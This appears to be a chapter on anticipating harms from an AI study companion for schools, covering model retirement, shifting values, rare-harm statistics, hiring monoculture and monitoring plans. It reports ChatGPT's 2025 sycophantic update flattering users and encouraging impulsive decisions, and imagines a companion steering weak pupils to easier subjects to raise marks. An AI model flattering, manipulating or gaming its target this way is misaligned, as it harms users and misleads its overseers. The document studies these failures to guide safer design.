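General-purpose models have no fixed list of uses to review. Boyarskaya and colleagues give the example of software that classified product reviews as positive or negative and that people later used to predict suicidal intent. In the later use, an error could mean missing someone at risk of suicide rather than misreading a complaint about a product.

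Developers may also tell a system what to achieve but not how. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, argue that this gives developers less control over the system's behaviour, though they remain responsible for it. For example, a companion told to raise average marks might steer weaker pupils towards easier subjects without anyone having instructed it to.

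The supplier can then replace the model. Facchini had language models decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name, pronouns and university. A year after the September 2025 audit of four models, suppliers had retired two, and a third was no longer available through the service used for the audit. The fourth had the same name but showed a significantly different pattern of bias. It still favoured graduates of elite universities, but by about a fifth less. The retired models' successors also favoured these graduates, to varying degrees.

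Only one model was available under the same name in both years, and Facchini cannot establish what changed in it. There is less doubt that a supplier can change a model during a school's contract. Suppliers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, while a school usually signs for at least a year.

In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) examined how developers on the code-sharing site GitHub responded when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google retired models. Developers made an estimated 82% of the replacements after the shutdown date. Some of those products were idle, but about 40% of the late changes repaired a live product. Some failures were silent. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Only 4.5% of the developers' messages mentioned a set of tests, so many teams may have changed models without checking how the new one behaved.

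### Values that shift

A team can describe people's values accurately and still be out of date a few years later. *Design for value change* (2018) pointed out that research on value-sensitive design had paid little attention to values that change while people adopt and use a technology. Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Value Change and Technological Design*, give several examples:

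- **A value becomes relevant.** Engineers designed wind turbines mainly for sustainability. Health became a concern when studies found that the noise disturbed people living nearby.
- **Priorities change.** Car designers first concentrated on protecting the people inside, and later gave more attention to cyclists and pedestrians.
- **A value changes its meaning.** Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera, made some people feel watched even when it collected no information. For them, privacy meant more than control over data.

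The study companion might change how pupils think about friendship. Pupils interviewed before release may think it normal to ring a classmate for help. After three years, they may think it rude to bother a friend with something a chatbot could answer. Hannah would then have a reason not to ring Leila, even if both missed having those calls.

### Why a small trial misses rare harms

Suppose the companion says something dangerous in one conversation out of 100,000. The chance that a pilot of 2,000 conversations includes at least one case is

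1 − (1 − 1/100,000)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2%.

If half a million pupils later have 20 conversations a week each, that makes ten million conversations and about 100 cases every week.

A pilot with no cases is therefore weak evidence of safety. After 2,000 harmless conversations, the team can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 670. At ten million conversations a week, a rate just under that would mean about 15,000 cases a week. To have a 95% chance of including one case of the rarer harm, the pilot would need about 300,000 conversations, and somebody would still have to notice it. These figures hold only if pupils in the pilot resemble those who come later, and schools that volunteer may have more staff and fewer pupils in distress.

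Rates of this kind are realistic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used privacy-preserving software to classify 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude. Sharma and McCain worked at the time for Anthropic, which makes Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a belief that others were persecuting them. About one in 300 showed signs of a severely vulnerable user. These figures mostly measure the potential for harm, because conversations seldom show what the person did next.

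A team can learn more from a small test by repeating each question many times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each question is to produce a bad answer, even if it almost never does, and use the riskiest questions to forecast the highest risk in a much larger set. When they extrapolated from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

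That is much better than counting failures, but it only works if the test questions resemble real ones and the team can define a bad answer. The team cannot use it to forecast dependence, because a pupil may come to depend on the product even when every answer is good.

### The same mistake everywhere

A team can't detect some harms by studying a single product, however many conversations it examines. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, all five reject 0.2⁵ of these applicants, or about 3 in 10,000. If all five use the same model and it makes the same errors for each employer, they all reject the same 20%, or 2,000 in 10,000.

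In both cases, each employer would find a 20% error rate in its own review. Reviewing the products separately cannot reveal the difference between the cases, because that difference depends on whether the employers reject the same people each time.

Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) explains that few organisations can afford to build their own systems, so many rely on the same ones. According to *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), sharing only some components may also make outcomes more alike. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) adds that a shared algorithm can lower the average quality of decisions as well as shutting out particular people.

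*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best real-world evidence. It uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all of which used software from pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and algorithms recommended some of them based on how they played. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, which was more than independent decisions would produce. By contrast, the results of an earlier experiment with 83,000 invented applications to 108 large firms fitted the assumption of independence well.

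The researchers also ran 939 real applicants through 495 of the company's models. Every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, a person would have to apply for 25 positions similar to those they had chosen, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. The researchers did not measure how well anyone would have done the job, so the data cannot show how many rejections were mistakes.

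Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the danger is overstated. With a fixed number of jobs and applicants, the same number of people end up without work whether or not firms share an algorithm, because a firm whose first choice has taken another job hires the next person on its list. The five-employer calculation counts rejections rather than unemployed people. Separate algorithms would put more people in work only if they created more jobs.

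This is a good correction to the claim that monoculture must leave more people jobless. It does less to answer the worry that the same people lose every time. Over ten years, a shared algorithm could keep ranking the same person last, while varied algorithms would rank different people last. In response to a related point, Hedden and Raghavan say that firms often change their algorithms, which would help if the changes altered who came last.

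Their argument also depends on jobs being scarce, whereas any number of pupils can receive a correct explanation of photosynthesis. If 5,000 schools use tutors built on one model that explains a topic badly, pupils in all of them may learn the same mistake, and no other pupil gains a correct explanation as a result.

### What could anyone have known?

An effect was findable if evidence about it existed or a feasible trial would have produced some, and unknowable if it depended on chance or on something that did not yet exist. The table applies this test to the study companion at the ideation stage.

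| Effect | Could the team have known? |
|---|---|
| Pupils confide in the companion at night | Yes. People have confided in chatbots since the 1960s |
| The supplier retires the model during a school's contract | Yes, though not the date |
| Thousands of schools teach the same mistake | Yes, as a possibility, but only by looking beyond one school |
| Pupils like Omar stop asking questions | Partly. The team could visit classes where most pupils already use a chatbot |
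| Pupils in 2036 no longer care whether a tutor's records are private | No. A scenario can raise the possibility, but no present evidence can settle it |
| A future app combines the companion's records with data that nobody collects yet | No, except in the general sense that stored data attract new uses |

Google Glass falls between the two groups. Someone who reasoned only about data would not have predicted that people would feel watched by a camera that was switched off, but a small trial could have revealed it.

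Teams could have foreseen most of the effects in the table at least partly, but they would have had to talk to schools, suppliers and competitors. It is therefore often an exaggeration to say that nobody could have known. For effects that teams can't foresee, they need other preparation, such as storing less data and keeping the product easy to change.

### Remedy 1: study the whole sector

A sector-wide analysis follows the same people across many products or compares the errors of products that share a supplier. The hiring study shows that this can work, since it found repeated rejection that no single employer had the records to detect.

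However, it cannot replace separate reviews. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, and US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The combined data hid disparities that Bommasani and colleagues found when they examined each position separately. For Black applicants, 10.6% of positions fell below 0.8 by a statistically significant margin.

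Access is the main obstacle. The researchers needed the company's agreement, and a start-up cannot demand its rivals' records. Regulators, exam boards and large groups of schools are better placed. An exam board, for example, might notice the same odd mistake about photosynthesis in thousands of scripts, though it would miss lost friendships because exams don't measure them.

### Remedy 2: release in stages

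In a staged release, a team gives the product to a few people, then to more, and stops if something goes wrong. This limits how many people an early fault can hurt, and it can reveal reactions that nobody would predict from a description. But it will probably miss harms that are rare, take years, or arise only when nearly everyone has the product. For example, if only three pupils in Omar's class had the companion, he would still be putting up his hand, so the trial would not show the harm.

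A trial can also measure the wrong thing. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had passed automated tests and a small trial, in which users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because the trial looked good. The company had discussed sycophancy before but had no test for it in its release process.

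A larger trial of the same kind might have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

### Remedy 3: monitor, with agreed conditions for stopping

The same episode is evidence for monitoring. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, saw by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended, changed its instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. Few physical products could be withdrawn so quickly. But the fault was easy to notice and affected a huge number of users, whereas a slow loss of confidence among pupils would not produce a clear signal in one weekend.

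Teams should decide before release what would make them stop, because people find reasons to continue once they have something to lose. OpenAI's testers had a doubt but no agreed rule for acting on it. The company has since committed to blocking a launch based on such judgements, even when the numbers look good.

Sharma and colleagues found that users gave higher approval ratings than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower them. A company that relies on falling ratings to detect harm could therefore miss these conversations.

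For when a supplier changes a model, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes gates that automatically block a new model if it fails preset standards. This is sensible, but a gate can only delay an upgrade, not keep a retired model running. Longer notice would help. Kim found that only 14% of the changes came late when OpenAI gave a year's notice of closing one service, compared with 79–98% for Anthropic models with 60 to 114 days' notice. Part of that difference may be because the OpenAI service needed a larger rewrite and so more planning.

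### Remedy 4: return to the original values

A team can also set a date for repeating its interviews and revising its definitions. Van Der Weij and colleagues recommend attention to values throughout a product's life, and *Value Change Sensitive Design* makes a similar case. Both rely on arguments rather than trials, so this remedy has the weakest evidence of the four. It also works only if the team can act on what it learns. Van Der Weij and colleagues therefore favour products that people can adjust, and they prefer designs that are good enough under several sets of values to a design that is perfect for one.

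Scheduled audits alone are not enough. Facchini wants a new audit whenever a supplier changes a model, because with a fixed yearly date a school could rely on an expired result for months. de Jong warns that promises of flexibility often lead only to periodic evaluation, and that some dangers require precautions before release. New interviews may also miss a loss that people have stopped noticing, so the team should keep the original answers and interview some pupils who have never used the companion.

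### A monitoring plan for the study companion

The plan below is for the version that keeps a list of difficult topics and deletes the conversations. Its thresholds are invented, and the team would have to agree on its own thresholds before the first school signs.

| What the team checks | When | Condition | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 homework questions and 100 scripted emergencies | Before any change of model, and every week | Fewer than 490 first replies give only a hint, or the companion recognises fewer than 95 emergencies | Keep the old model. If it is no longer available, switch off the failing feature, or the whole companion if emergencies fail |
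| Reports of serious harm from anyone, including classmates without an account | Every day | One confirmed case in which the companion encouraged self-harm | Suspend the companion everywhere until the team has found the cause |
| Number of pupils active after midnight, without reading their messages | Every month | More than 3% on at least three nights a week | Add a night-time limit and interview pupils |
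| Tests taken without the companion, compared with similar classes that do not have it | Every term | Users do clearly worse in two successive terms | Accept no new schools, and let existing ones leave their contracts |
| Homework clubs, tutors' hours and questions asked in class, pooled across schools and, if possible, rival products | Every year | A clear fall compared with schools that use few chatbots | Publish the result and discuss it with schools before expanding |
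| Stakeholders, definitions and value tensions | Every year, and after a sale, a new kind of use or a major model change | A group objects strongly to something it once accepted, or a new group appears | Reopen the design requirements, including the decision to sell the product at all |

The weekly test can fail by chance. A companion that gives only a hint in exactly 98% of first replies would score below 490 out of 500, and so fail, in about 42% of tests. At 99%, it would fail only about 1% of the time. The team should therefore aim for 99%, because it will soon learn to ignore an alarm that often goes off by chance.

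The person outside sales who can halt the project should also be able to enforce these conditions without asking the director. Schools need a copy of the plan, with a telephone number and a paper worksheet to use when the company switches off the companion. The company will find it much harder to switch it off if that would leave pupils with no help at all.
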